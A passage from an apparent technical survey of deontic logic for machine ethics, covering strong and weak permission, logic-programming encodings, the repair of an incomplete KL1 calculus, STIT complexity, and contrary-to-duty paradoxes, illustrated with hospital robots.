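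Adding the premise that fetching water harms nobody doesn't help, because f → ¬h is also true in the countermodel, where the robot fetches nothing. The premise shows that the first rule gives no reason to forbid the errand, but something else still might. In standard deontic logic, a consistent list of duties and prohibitions proves an action permissible only if it also proves the action obligatory. If the robot can fulfill the whole list without performing the action, there is a model whose only acceptable world is one where the robot fulfills the list and doesn't perform the action.

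The proof requirement therefore prevents this robot from taking any action. It can prove that it may refrain from harming people, but not that it may fetch water, open a door or say good morning. It cannot even prove that it may leave the water where it is, so it may stand still only because its designers exempted inaction from the requirement.

### Two kinds of permission

In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*, von Wright rejects the view, which he had earlier accepted, that whatever the rules don't forbid is permissible. He calls an act permissible in the *weak* sense if the authority that issues the norms has not forbidden it, and in the *strong* sense if the authority has, roughly speaking, considered the act and decided to permit it. A strong permission can also follow from other norms without the authority noticing. Under the two rules, fetching water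 is permissible only in the weak sense.

Standard deontic logic makes the difference easy to miss, because it defines Pf as ¬O¬f, "it is not the case that f is forbidden". That sounds like weak permission. But a robot under the proof requirement has to *derive* this formula from its premises Γ, whereas weak permission only requires that the robot cannot derive the prohibition:

- **explicit (strong) permission:** Γ ⊢ ¬O¬f
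- **default (weak) permission:** Γ ⊬ O¬f

The legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin express the distinction between strong and weak permission in the logic itself. Åqvist's (2008) *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions* gives their account a possible-worlds semantics, with an operator N for "it follows from what the authority has issued that" and an operator M for "it is compatible with what the authority has issued that". Strong permission is NPf and weak permission is MPf.

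*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) shows that strong permission implies weak permission, as one would expect, in a logic where rules can defeat one another. In Åqvist's semantics, the implication fails when an authority contradicts itself. Everything follows from contradictory rulings and nothing is compatible with them, so every act is strongly permissible and none is weakly permissible.

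David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre distinguish further kinds of permission in input/output logic, which treats norms as pairs of conditions and consequences. Pigozzi and van der Torre (*Journal of Applied Logics*, 2017) illustrate them with one duty for people who work to pay taxes and one explicit permission for adults to vote.

- Something has a **negative permission** if the duties don't require its opposite.
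- It has a **static permission** if it follows from the duties together with at most one explicit permission. Unemployed adults may vote in this sense.
- It has a **dynamic permission** if forbidding it would prevent someone from using a static permission. "The unemployed may vote" is true in this sense, although it doesn't mention age, because a ban on voting by the unemployed would affect unemployed adults.

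Static permission suits the proof requirement best. It uses only one explicit permission at a time, so a robot can't combine a permission to give one painkiller with a permission to give another. Dynamic permission mainly restricts the people who make the rules. A robot at a polling station that knew only that someone was unemployed could not safely conclude that the person may vote, since the person might be twelve. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* extends the account to the whole family of input/output logics.

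### Listing the permissions

The most direct remedy is to add Pf to the policy, which gives the robot a one-line proof. Bringsjord's group wanted a policy to classify every basic action in this way. Von Wright thought nobody could list all conceivable acts, because new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change. For example, people could not get drunk before someone discovered how to make alcohol. Similarly, when a hospital installs a new lift, its robots can perform actions that an older list doesn't mention.

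The list would also have to be very detailed, because Pf does not prove that the robot may fetch water *and* use the patients' lift. Pf is true if the robot fetches water in at least one acceptable world, and the robot might use the stairs in that world.

Explicit permissions have an advantage when there are several authorities. Pigozzi and van der Torre credit Bulygin with observing that a lower authority can't prohibit what a higher one has permitted. A ward manager can't ban robots from fetching water if the hospital's board has explicitly permitted it, but if the board has said nothing, the manager's ban is valid and the weak permission disappears. The board can also strengthen an explicit permission. In von Wright's terms, it becomes a *right* if the board forbids others to hinder the robot, and a *claim* if the board orders them to make the errand possible.

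### Closing the policy

Von Wright calls a system of norms *closed* if one of its norms permits everything that the system doesn't forbid, and *open* if it has no such norm. Verenich sorts legal systems by the same test in *The Gaps in Legal Systems*.

Adding the axiom ¬Fp → Pp ("if p is not forbidden, then p is permissible") doesn't close the policy. ¬Fp and Pp both abbreviate ¬O¬p, so the axiom adds nothing and the robot still can't prove ¬Ff. A useful closure rule has to depend on what Γ proves: if Γ does not prove Ff, add Pf to Γ. Standard deontic logic is decidable, so designers could in principle test each action on a list and add a permission for every one that Γ doesn't prove forbidden.

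For a plain list of prohibitions, the added permissions never cause a contradiction, since a model can contain a separate acceptable world for each permissible action. They can contradict other kinds of policy. Suppose the robot knows that one of two lifts is off limits but not which one (Fa ∨ Fb). Γ proves neither Fa nor Fb, so the rule adds Pa and Pb, which together contradict Γ.

Conditional prohibitions can make Γ inconsistent when new facts are recorded. Suppose the policy forbids fetching water for a patient who is about to have surgery. Γ doesn't prove Ff until someone records the surgery, and by then the rule has already added Pf. Designers therefore have to remove the added permissions and apply the rule again whenever the facts change.

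The opposite closure rule, that whatever is not permissible is forbidden, fails because the robot's two rules explicitly permit neither fetching water nor not fetching it. Both would then be forbidden, which the no-conflict axiom excludes. Von Wright considers a weaker version that forbids only *doing* what has no permission, so refraining is always permissible. The proof requirement has the same effect if the robot needs no proof to refrain from acting.

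### Permission in logic programs

Logic programming builds the first kind of closure into the reasoning. A logic program is a collection of rules, and its *default negation*, written "not", succeeds when the program fails to prove something. The water policy could look like this, with ← for "if":

- permitted(X) ← action(X), not forbidden(X)
- forbidden(X) ← harms(X)
- forbidden(X) ← deceives(X)
- action(fetch_water)

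The program cannot derive that fetching water harms or deceives anyone, so it concludes that the errand is permissible. If a nurse then records that the patient is about to have surgery, and another rule implies that water would harm such a patient, the program derives that the errand is prohibited and no longer concludes that it is permissible.

With default negation, losing data can make an action permissible, which never happens in standard deontic logic. If someone deletes the record of the surgery, the program permits the errand again. Dyoub and colleagues still consider such logics suitable for machine ethics because ethical rules allow exceptions.

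*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses default negation to encode deontic logic itself. In answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming, a program can have several solutions, called answer sets, which serve as possible worlds. ASP has both default negation, written "not p", and strong negation, written −p, which holds only if the program establishes that p is false. If a program contains no information about p, "not p" succeeds and −p fails.

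Gupta and colleagues translate a negation before a deontic operator as default negation, and a negation before a sentence as strong negation. "It is permissible that p", or ¬O¬p, thus becomes "not −p", which means that the program has no proof of −p. They translate a standalone norm as a constraint, which discards answer sets.

| Norm | Answer sets that the constraint discards | Translation when the norm is a condition in another rule |
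|---|---|---|
| Op | those without p | p |
| Fp | those without −p | −p |
| Pp | those with −p | not −p |

Constraints only discard answer sets, so they can't derive that an action is forbidden. Suppose a constraint forbids harm and the program contains the rule that fetching water causes harm. The program still doesn't derive −fetch, so "not −fetch" succeeds and fetching water seems permissible. Yet if we add "fetch" as a fact, no answer set remains. Gupta and colleagues tell programmers to supply the rules that establish −p, here −fetch. Programmers could also test an action by adding it to the program and checking whether any answer set remains.

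A second difficulty is that the deontic operators disappear, so −p has to express both "p is forbidden" and "p is false". If a robot has permission to fetch water but truthfully records that it isn't fetching any, the constraint for the permission discards every answer set. Gupta and colleagues encode the rule that people who are *required* to wear a hazmat suit must evacuate when an alarm sounds, but their translation applies to anyone who *is* wearing one, including a visitor who tries on a suit in a safe part of the building. The program for the water policy avoids this problem by using a separate predicate, "forbidden".

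Default negation can also keep a prohibition in force. In another of their examples, diners must not eat with their fingers unless they are served asparagus. The prohibition applies unless the program proves that asparagus is served, so here a missing fact makes the agent more cautious.

When a permission depends on the absence of a proof, an overseer may want evidence that no proof exists. Gupta and colleagues use the ASP system s(CASP), which prints a tree of reasons for its answers. For a borrower who fell ill and returned a car two hours late, the tree has more than sixty lines, many of which record searches that found nothing.

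*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) presents a proof calculus in which each line of a derivation records what the premises must entail and what they must not entail. In one example, men ought to wear tefillin during prayer unless it is nighttime, so the duty lapses if the premises come to entail that it is night. The underlying propositional calculus also has rules for deriving that a conclusion does not follow, which gives an overseer a derivation of that fact rather than only a report that a search for a proof failed.

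### Two rules of conduct

One rule lets an agent take an action only if it proves that the action is permissible, and another lets it take any action that it does not prove is forbidden. The table compares the two rules for an agent that finds every proof that exists.

| What Γ proves about the action | Act only if permission is proved | Act unless a prohibition is proved |
|---|---|---|
| It is permissible | acts | acts |
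| It is forbidden | refrains | refrains |
| Neither | refrains | acts |
| Both, because Γ is inconsistent | acts | refrains |

In the last row, Γ is inconsistent and so proves every permission. The rule that usually makes an agent more cautious therefore lets it do anything, while the other rule stops it completely.

An incomplete calculus moves actions into the third row. For example, the medication robot whose programmer forgot the distribution axiom can no longer prove that it may record a dose, so under the proof requirement it leaves this harmless and useful task undone.

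To see what the same omission does under the other rule, suppose the policy contains O¬h and O(t → h), where t is "the robot serves water from the laboratory tank". The complete calculus proves that serving this water is forbidden:

1. O¬h, a premise
2. O(t → h), a premise
3. O((t → h) → (¬h → ¬t)), by necessitation, since the formula inside is a tautology
4. O(¬h → ¬t), from 2 and 3 by distribution
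5. O¬t, from 1 and 4 by distribution

Without distribution, the robot cannot continue the proof past line 3. If it acts whenever it has not proved a prohibition, it serves the water. A time limit on proofs has the same effect, so a robot with a slower processor would prove fewer prohibitions and treat more actions as permitted.

The second rule can fail even with a complete calculus and unlimited time, because some prohibitions don't follow until the robot knows the relevant facts. It can therefore permit a plan that would violate a duty once the robot carried it out. For example, the policy might contain p → Oq, "if the robot gives the medication, it has a duty to record the dose". Before the robot gives the medication, this formula doesn't prove that giving it *without* recording the dose is forbidden. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe the same problem with their tax rule. Under the simpler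 input/output logics, working without paying taxes is permissible by default as long as nobody is known to be working. Stronger versions of the logic avoid this result but have their own difficulties with duties that arise from violations.

Even when a robot must prove that an action is permissible, its database can also introduce default negation. Hospitals may record only the allergies they know about. If a programmer fills each gap with "not allergic", the robot's proof that it may give a medication depends on the hospital having recorded every allergy.

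Designers can combine the two rules, as in the Lean checker for language-model agents, which allows a call only if it is explicitly permitted and not prohibited. A hospital could require both conditions for medication and life support, and only the absence of a prohibition for errands. But bringing water is an errand, so the robot would bring it to a patient about to have surgery unless someone had recorded the surgery.

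## What happens when the calculus proves less than the semantics entails?

If the calculus is incomplete, a robot under the proof requirement refuses some actions that its policy allows, and it may also overlook duties. The medication robot had this problem because a programmer forgot the distribution axiom. Logicians can make a similar mistake when they design a calculus, and it may go unnoticed for years. Evans, Sergot and Stephenson (2019), in *Formalizing Kant's Rules*, conjectured that the calculus for their logic KL1 was complete. In October 2026, Presa and colleagues refuted the conjecture with four rules about three acts.

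### Rules for "must" and "may"

KL1 is related to input/output logic and formalizes Immanuel Kant's concept of a rule. As Evans and colleagues read him, rules connect acts, which are neither true nor false. KL1 has one arrow for commands and another for permissions.

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p ⇒ q ∨ r | If you are doing p, do q or r (or both)! |
| p ⇝ q | If you are doing p, feel free to do q! |
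| ⊤ ⇝ p | Feel free to do p! |
| p ∧ q ⇒ ⊥ | Never do p and q together! |

To find out what a set of rules allows, we start with the acts an agent is already performing. If the agent is performing every act on the left of a rule, it can add an act from the right, whether the rule is a command or a permission. It can do this any number of times. We then discard every package of acts that breaks a command. The remaining packages are the *outcomes*.

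Suppose a robot may give either of two painkillers but never both. The rules are ⊤ ⇝ p, ⊤ ⇝ q and p ∧ q ⇒ ⊥. If the robot starts by doing nothing, it can reach four packages: neither painkiller, p alone, q alone, or both. The third rule excludes giving both, which leaves three outcomes.

In KL1, a set of rules *entails* a further rule if adding that rule never changes the outcomes, whatever the agent is doing at the start. This differs from truth in all models, which would only require that every package of acts satisfying the premises also satisfy the conclusion. No package can break a permission, so every package satisfies every permission, and under that definition an empty policy would entail that the robot may do anything. In KL1, an empty policy does not entail the permission ⊤ ⇝ p, because adding it creates a new outcome in which the robot does p.

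The definition also blocks an inference that is valid in standard deontic logic. "Post the letter!" does not entail "Post the letter or set fire to the school!", because the second command would add an outcome in which the agent does both. Evans and colleagues want to exclude such outcomes because Kant held that every act must be grounded in a rule.

### A permission without a proof

The KL1 calculus has twelve rules of inference. The most delicate one chains permissions together. Evans and colleagues illustrate the danger with two permissions. If you visit the south of France, you may enter a naturist resort, and if you enter a naturist resort, you may undress entirely. It should not follow that if you visit the south of France, you may undress entirely.

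They therefore restricted the rule. A reasoner may infer p ⇝ r from p ⇝ q and p ∧ q ⇝ r only if it can also derive p ∧ r ⇒ q. In the example, p ∧ r ⇒ q would be a command that anyone undressing in the south of France be in a naturist resort. If several intermediate acts are possible, the final act must require a particular one.

This restriction is too strict. Presa and colleagues state their counterexample in letters, but it also works for a hospital robot that gives injections (i) and can work with a doctor (d) or a nurse (n):

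1. ⊤ ⇝ d ∨ n: feel free to work with the doctor or the nurse.
2. d ⇝ i: if you are working with the doctor, feel free to give an injection.
3. n ⇝ i: if you are working with the nurse, feel free to give an injection.
4. i ⇒ d ∨ n: if you are giving an injection, work with the doctor or the nurse.

Do these rules entail ⊤ ⇝ i, "feel free to give an injection"? If the robot starts out doing nothing, there are seven possible outcomes. It can continue to do nothing, or it can work with the doctor, the nurse or both, in each case with or without giving an injection. Rule 4 excludes the only other combination, an injection without a colleague.

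Adding ⊤ ⇝ i lets the robot begin with the injection, but rule 4 still requires a colleague. The robot could already reach the same package by joining the colleague first and then using rule 2 or 3, so the seven outcomes stay the same. The same holds for every other starting point, so the four rules entail the permission.

The calculus cannot derive it. Chaining the permissions through the doctor would require i ⇒ d, a command to work with the doctor during every injection. This command doesn't hold because the robot may give an injection with only the nurse. Likewise, i ⇒ n doesn't hold because the robot may give an injection with only the doctor. Rule 4 requires one colleague or the other, but a command of that form doesn't satisfy the restriction on chaining.

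Presa and colleagues also had to exclude every indirect derivation, including those that mention acts outside the example. They proved that if the calculus derives a rule with i on the right, then i, d or n appears on its left. The four premises have this property, and all twelve inference rules preserve it. The permission ⊤ ⇝ i has none of these on its left, so the calculus cannot derive it.

Evans and colleagues tested their conjecture on random samples of around 100,000 rules before publishing it and found no counterexample, though they said they would prefer a proof. With only three acts, there are 128 possible rules and more than ten million sets of four rules, so random samples can easily miss a small counterexample.

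### The repaired calculus

The repair changes only the restriction on chaining. The final act must now require at least one of the intermediate acts, but not any particular one. Rule 4 states this requirement, so the repaired calculus derives ⊤ ⇝ i from the four rules in one step. The calculus still blocks the inference about the south of France, because nothing requires people who undress there to be in a resort.

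Presa and colleagues prove that the repaired calculus is sound, and complete for finite sets of rules. The completeness proof considers all the acts that an agent could add in a single step. Suppose the rules entail a permission for some act that the agent can't add directly. Any outcome containing that act must then also contain one of the acts that the agent can add directly, so these can serve as the intermediate acts in the repaired rule. The same argument then applies after each of them, and it ends because a finite set of rules can add only finitely many acts.

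The derivations in this proof mention only acts that appear in the premises or the conclusion. A program can therefore decide any question about a finite policy by deriving rules about those acts until no new ones appear. This may take a long time, since a policy with twenty acts has over two trillion possible rules.

Completeness fails for some infinite policies. Suppose there are infinitely many acts, the policy commands all of them, and the agent starts with a finite set of acts. An outcome then contains only finitely many acts, so no outcome satisfies the whole policy, and the policy entails a contradiction. But a derivation uses only finitely many premises, and an agent can obey any finite number of these commands, so no sound calculus with finite derivations can derive the contradiction. Presa and colleagues leave open whether completeness holds for a version of the logic that also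 allows infinite starting sets.

They used Agda, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle and Lean, to check the counterexample and to check that the repaired calculus is sound and complete. Agda checks the main file in about five seconds, but people still have to compare the file's definitions with those of Evans and colleagues. Presa found the counterexample without AI, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop the proofs and the Agda files.

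Evans and colleagues also extended KL1. KL2 adds negation. Presa and colleagues proved that the repaired rule makes KL2's calculus complete for finite sets of rules, though they did this on paper and not in Agda. KL3 adds quantifiers, which a policy needs for rules about "every patient". Its completeness is still an open question, because rules that say "there is some …" can introduce new individuals without end.

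### What the robot would wrongly refuse

Suppose someone asks the robot at the start of its shift to take on an injection for the afternoon, before anyone knows whether the doctor or the nurse will be free. With the original calculus, the robot can't prove ⊤ ⇝ i, so it refuses. It can use rule 2 once the doctor joins it, but by then it may have turned down the task. An engineer who spots the gap could add ⊤ ⇝ i to the policy by hand. This is safe because an entailed rule never changes the outcomes, but the engineer would have to find every such gap.

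In KL1, a proof of permission isn't enough to show that an action is safe, even with the repaired calculus, because commands override permissions. After the robot has given one painkiller, "feel free to give the other" is still a premise, so the robot can trivially prove that permission, although giving both is forbidden. Similarly, ⊤ ⇝ i doesn't allow the robot to inject without a colleague. Designers who use KL1 should therefore also require that everything the robot plans to do, taken together, forms an outcome.

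### Reasoning about several agents

Horty's logic doesn't have KL1's gap, because Murakami's axioms for it are complete. It is also decidable, so the remaining question is how long it can take to decide whether a formula is valid, especially when a policy covers several robots.

For the part of the logic that deals with agency alone, without duties or time, Ming Xu gave complete axioms, so the calculus proves everything the semantics entails. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) simplifies those axioms. Besides "agent i sees to it that", this part of the logic has an operator for what is *settled*, meaning true whatever the agents now choose. The paper shows that with two or more agents, "it is settled that p" is equivalent to "agent 1 sees to it that agent 0 sees to it that p".

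This equivalence follows from the independence of agents. Whatever R1 chooses, all of R2's options stay open, so R1 can't guarantee that R2 will close a door unless the door will be closed anyway. Agents in Horty's logic have only duties they can fulfill, so a hospital can't use the logic to give R1 a duty to see to it that R2 brings about an outcome, unless that outcome is already settled.

The complexity results concern *satisfiability*, the question of whether a formula is true somewhere in some model. Proof search depends on the same question, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when there is no countermodel.

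Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete with one agent, as it is in propositional logic. A satisfiable formula has a model whose size grows at most with the square of the formula's length, so a program can check a proposed model quickly. With two or more agents, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, and every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. The method of Balbiani and colleagues may have to consider models with up to 2ⁿ worlds for a formula of length n, which is over a billion when n is 30. Murakami's logic contains all these formulas, so its satisfiability problem is at least as hard.

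These results apply to the hardest formulas of a given length, and the formulas in a real policy may be much easier. The four queries about R1 and R2, for instance, each needed only a few steps. But designers can't assume that every query about a larger policy will be as easy.

### Groups of agents

Two robots may be able to lift a patient that neither could lift alone, so a policy might say that R1 and R2 *together* ought to see to it that the patient is in bed. To express such policies, logicians add an operator for each group of agents. A group sees to it that p if p is true in every world compatible with the choices of all its members.

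Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, proved two negative results about this logic. They apply when there are at least three agents and the language has an operator for every group, even without operators for time or duty.

- The logic is undecidable, so no algorithm answers every question about satisfiability correctly.
- No finite list of axiom patterns is complete if modus ponens and necessitation are the only rules of inference.

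To see why groups make such a difference, we can picture three agents, R1, R2 and a nurse, and treat each world as a point in a three-dimensional grid, with one coordinate for each agent's choice. A joint choice by R1 and R2 fixes two coordinates and leaves only the nurse's free, so the operator for this pair ranges over a line of worlds parallel to one axis. The operators for the other two pairs range over lines parallel to the other axes. Logicians already knew that the logic of such lines is undecidable in three or more dimensions and has no finite axiomatization of the usual kind. Herzig and Schwarzentruber translated it into the logic of groups, which therefore has both problems too.

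The second result favors encoding this logic through its semantics, because no finite list of ordinary axioms is complete for it. The truth condition for groups takes one line, and for a fixed number of agents a programmer can write both it and the independence condition in first-order logic. First-order provers have complete calculi, so with enough time they can prove anything the policy entails, although the logic remains undecidable.

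A calculus can also succeed with less conventional rules. *Fixing Group STIT* (Khaitovich, 2023) describes a finite axiom system that uses such rules and an additional operator. Another option is to restrict which groups a policy can mention. If the collection of groups is small enough, the logic becomes decidable and has a finite axiomatization. Herzig and Schwarzentruber found that if the groups form a chain, with each contained in the next, satisfiability is only NP-complete. For example, a policy could mention R1 alone, R1 and R2 together, and the whole team, but not R2 alone.

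### Searches that return a proof or a countermodel

Labelled sequent calculi build a semantics into a proof calculus. Each formula in a derivation has a label that names a world, and the derivation also records how the worlds are related. Logicians turn the truth condition of each operator into a rule of inference.

A simple version for standard deontic logic shows how this works. To prove Oq from O(p → q) and Op, the program looks for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false:

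1. At world a, O(p → q) and Op are true and Oq is false.
2. Since Oq is false at a, there is a world b that is acceptable from a and where q is false.
3. Since the premises are true at a, both p → q and p are true at b.
4. Since p → q is true at b, either p is false there or q is true there.

Both options in line 4 contradict an earlier line, so the attempt fails in every case, and the record of that failure is a proof of Oq.

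If we replace Op with p, then p no longer has to be true at b. The program can therefore make p false there without contradiction and start building a countermodel.

But every world needs an acceptable world, so the program would add a world c that is acceptable from b, then a world d that is acceptable from c, and so on forever, unless it checks for loops. With that check, because no formulas constrain c or d, the program makes c acceptable from itself instead of adding d, and stops. The worlds a, b and c form a countermodel.

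Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, developed such a method for Horty's logic, replacing his numerical values with relations between worlds. Their algorithm checks for loops, always terminates, and returns either a proof or a countermodel. They point out that earlier work by Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello in Athena had no search procedure guaranteed to terminate and provided no explanation when a search failed. They also argue that a later algorithm for STIT without duties can run forever on some formulas because it doesn't check for loops.

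A robot can use the answers to determine whether its policy and the facts imply a given duty, whether a choice it is considering would comply with its duties, and whether it can still fulfill all its duties together. Lyon and van Berkel illustrate the logic with Jade, a cyclist who ought to ride on the left and can do so, but chooses not to.

Labelled calculi are also easy to adjust, because adding or removing a rule gives a calculus for a related logic. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* uses this to compare ten versions of the principle that agents can do what they ought to do. For instance, Horty's logic guarantees that an agent can fulfill each duty but not that it can break it, so an agent can have a duty to make two and two equal four. A stronger version of the principle can exclude such duties. A failed search for a proof that one version implies another can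 yield a countermodel, which shows that the implication doesn't hold.

Lyon and van Berkel caution that logical methods like theirs may not be the best choice when decisions must be fast. The loop check ensures that the search ends, but the complexity results still apply, so the search may end long after the patient needed the injection.

### When the search does not end

A question can be impractical to answer even in a decidable logic. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, calls a problem *intractable* if algorithms can solve it only with unrealistic amounts of time or memory. A self-driving ambulance can't wait for such an answer. For example, if a question depends on 60 unknown yes-or-no facts, a program that checks a billion combinations per second could need about 37 years to check them all.

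The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a hospital forbids its robot to start any program that would run forever and permits it to start all others. If a program stops, the robot can in principle prove this by simulating it to the end in a safe environment. If it never stops, the simulation never ends, and in some cases no other method will settle the question either. Every permission under this policy has a proof, but the robot can't set a time limit long enough to find all of them.

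The same is true of any undecidable logic that has a sound and complete calculus. A program that tries all derivations in order will eventually find every proof, but it will run forever on some formulas that have no proof. If engineers make it stop every time, it must miss some proofs.

When a search times out, the robot should record the result as "unknown", not as "forbidden". Suppose the policy says that if giving a medication is forbidden, the robot must return it to the pharmacy. If the robot records "forbidden" after a timeout, it will have a valid proof that it must return medication the patient needs.

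The right next step depends on whether the search timed out or returned a countermodel. If it returned a countermodel, more computing time won't help, and the overseers need to supply a fact or a rule. If it timed out, a longer search, a different prover or a simpler formulation of the question might still produce a proof.

How long the robot should search for a proof depends on what happens while it waits. If it must bring pain medication within ten minutes and needs three minutes to reach the room, it has at most seven minutes to find one. It should call a nurse well before that, because the nurse also needs time to get there.

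Overseers can then run the unanswered question overnight on a faster computer. If they find a proof, they can often generalize it into a rule such as "if the patient has no recorded allergy to this drug and has had no dose in the last six hours, the robot may give one". The next time a patient asks, the robot only needs to check whether those conditions hold.

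## What happens when duties conflict or have already been violated?

A hospital's robots work alongside people, who sometimes fail to do what they ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues saw this as a threat to their own method. Their two conditions on conduct describe robots that always act rightly, and do not cover situations that someone else's failure has already made immoral. Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* that machine ethics researchers seem to have overlooked such problems, although deontic logicians have long known about them.

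### The surgeon who does not operate

Roderick Chisholm published the standard example in 1963. Bringsjord and colleagues retell it with a surgeon called Jones. Let s be "Jones performs a lifesaving operation" and t be "Jones tells the patient that he will perform it".

1. Os: Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O¬t: if Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
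4. ¬s: Jones doesn't operate.

Line 3 is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which applies because someone has violated another obligation. The situation is possible, yet standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from it.

5. Os → Ot, from 2 by distribution
6. Ot, by modus ponens from 1 and 5
7. O¬t, by modus ponens from 3 and 4
8. Ot → ¬O¬t, no conflict
9. ¬O¬t, by modus ponens from 6 and 8

Lines 7 and 9 contradict each other. Let k be "the robot switches off another patient's life support", which has nothing to do with Jones.

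10. O¬t ∨ Pk, from 7, because an "or" statement follows from either of its parts
11. Pk, from 9 and 10, because 9 rules out O¬t

The robot has proved that it may switch off the life support. The same two steps prove any other action permissible, so requiring a proof no longer rules out any action. A proof checker would accept all of these proofs because each step follows the rules.

The three rules become inconsistent only when someone records that Jones hasn't operated. Until then, Jones could satisfy them all by operating and telling the patient. Overseers who check the policy with a model finder will therefore find it consistent unless they also test it with violations added to the premises.

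Logicians can avoid the contradiction by moving an operator, but each way of doing so creates another problem. If they write the third sentence as O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from Os and adds nothing to the policy. The robot then derives Ot, which means Jones ought to tell the patient about an operation that won't take place. If they write the second sentence as s → Ot, the form that Furbach and colleagues recommend for conditional rules, the robot correctly derives O¬t. But s → Ot follows from ¬s, as does "if Jones operates, he ought to set fire to the ward". The robot also can't derive in advance that Jones ought to operate *and* tell the patient, which it might need for planning. In English, the four sentences are consistent and none follows from the others, and Benzmüller and colleagues note that a good formalization should preserve both properties.

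### Entailment fails too

Encoding the semantics instead of the calculus doesn't solve the problem. The first two sentences require t to be true at every world acceptable from the actual one. The other two require t to be false at all of those worlds. Seriality guarantees at least one such world, so no model contains a world where all four sentences are true. No countermodel exists, so the four sentences entail everything. A semantic embedding in HOL has the same problem, because HOL is also a classical logic.

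By contrast, a model checker never finds both Ot and ¬Ot true, because each formula is either true or false at any world of a given model. Suppose a model has two worlds. In the actual world, Jones neither operates nor tells the patient. In the only acceptable world, he does both and nobody touches the life support. The checker correctly classifies switching off the life support as impermissible.

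However, the policy is false in this model because O¬t, and therefore ¬s → O¬t, is false at the actual world. The checker reports that Jones ought to tell the patient about the operation, the opposite of what the policy requires, and gives no warning. The engineer would discover the problem only by also checking the four sentences, and no change to the model would make them all true.

### Ranking the worlds

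Standard deontic logic divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Once Jones has failed to operate, we need to compare the unacceptable ones with each other. Hansson and Åqvist developed logics for this, using a conditional operator O(q/p), which means "given p, it ought to be that q". Their models rank worlds from better to worse. O(q/p) is true if q is true at all the best worlds among those where p is true. An unconditional duty is a duty given a tautology, so it depends on the best worlds overall.

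| Rank | Does Jones operate? | Does he tell the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes |

In this model, Jones ought to operate, because he operates in the best world. Given that he operates, he ought to tell the patient, because rank 1 is better than rank 2. Given that he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient, because rank 3 is better than rank 4. These duties hold even in the worlds where he doesn't operate. The unconditional duty Ot also holds, but it doesn't contradict O(¬t/¬s), because the two formulas depend on different sets of worlds.

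Åqvist's system E places no restrictions on the ranking. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) presents a calculus for E that either finds a proof of a formula or produces a countermodel whose size is at most polynomial in the formula's length.

### A company that broke data-protection law

Benzmüller and colleagues found Chisholm's pattern in European data-protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and if it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them. The company has also agreed with its customer Peter to keep his data if it processes them lawfully, but it has processed them unlawfully.

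In standard deontic logic, the company ought to process the data lawfully and therefore ought to keep them. It also ought to erase them, because it has processed them unlawfully. Isabelle's provers derived both duties and then a contradiction, and Nitpick found no model. Benzmüller and colleagues also tested whether there was a duty to kill someone called Mary, who has nothing to do with the case, and the provers derived that duty too.

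They then rewrote the rules in system E:

- given that the law protects the data, the company ought to process them lawfully;
- given protected data and unlawful processing, it ought to erase them;
- given protected data and lawful processing, it ought not to erase them.

Nitpick now found a model of the rules and the violation, and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary. The provers no longer derived a contradiction before timing out.

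The published experiment with system E doesn't test whether the company must erase Peter's data, which is the question that matters most to the company. In E, "given unlawful processing, erase the data" and "the processing was unlawful" don't together imply an unconditional duty to erase the data. The rules imply an unconditional duty *not* to erase the data, because in the best worlds the company has processed them lawfully and keeps them. A machine that acted on its unconditional duties would therefore keep data that the law requires it to erase, so it must instead derive what it ought to do given the violation.

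Designers must then decide which facts to include after "given". They should include only facts that the agent cannot change, because otherwise the agent can excuse itself from its duties. For example, a robot that hasn't yet brought a patient's medication could take its own failure as given and derive a duty to apologize, even though it could still bring the medication.

Adding an irrelevant fact can also stop the robot from deriving a duty. Suppose there is a duty not to tell the patient if Jones doesn't operate. It doesn't follow that the same duty holds if he doesn't operate *and it is Tuesday*, because the best worlds without an operation might all fall on other days. Benzmüller and colleagues used Isabelle to prove a principle for transitive rankings, under which the duty carries over if it is Tuesday in at least one of those best worlds. Overseers would still have to supply premises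 from which the robot can prove that there is such a world.

System E has a further drawback for the proof requirement, in that a list of conditional duties never entails a permission, even a permission to do what is obligatory. Some models of E have no best worlds, for instance because every world is worse than some other world. In these models every duty is vacuously true and nothing is permissible. Since they satisfy any list of conditional duties, Nitpick's discovery of a model for the data-protection rules is weak evidence that the rules make sense together.

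Designers can exclude these models by requiring that whenever some world meets a condition, there is a best world among those that meet it. Åqvist's stronger system G makes this assumption, and *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) relates his systems to the corresponding classes of rankings. With this assumption, the company can prove that, given the violation, it may erase the data.

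But the assumption brings back the original problem when two duties conflict under the same condition. Suppose a tax rule requires the company to keep the data even after unlawful processing. In system E, there can then be no best world with unlawful processing, so under that condition everything is obligatory and nothing is permissible, and an agent under the proof requirement stops. In system G, the two duties and the violation are inconsistent, so the agent can prove every action permissible. A ranking of worlds helps with violated duties, but somebody still has to decide which of two conflicting duties takes priority.

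### A mistake in the semantics

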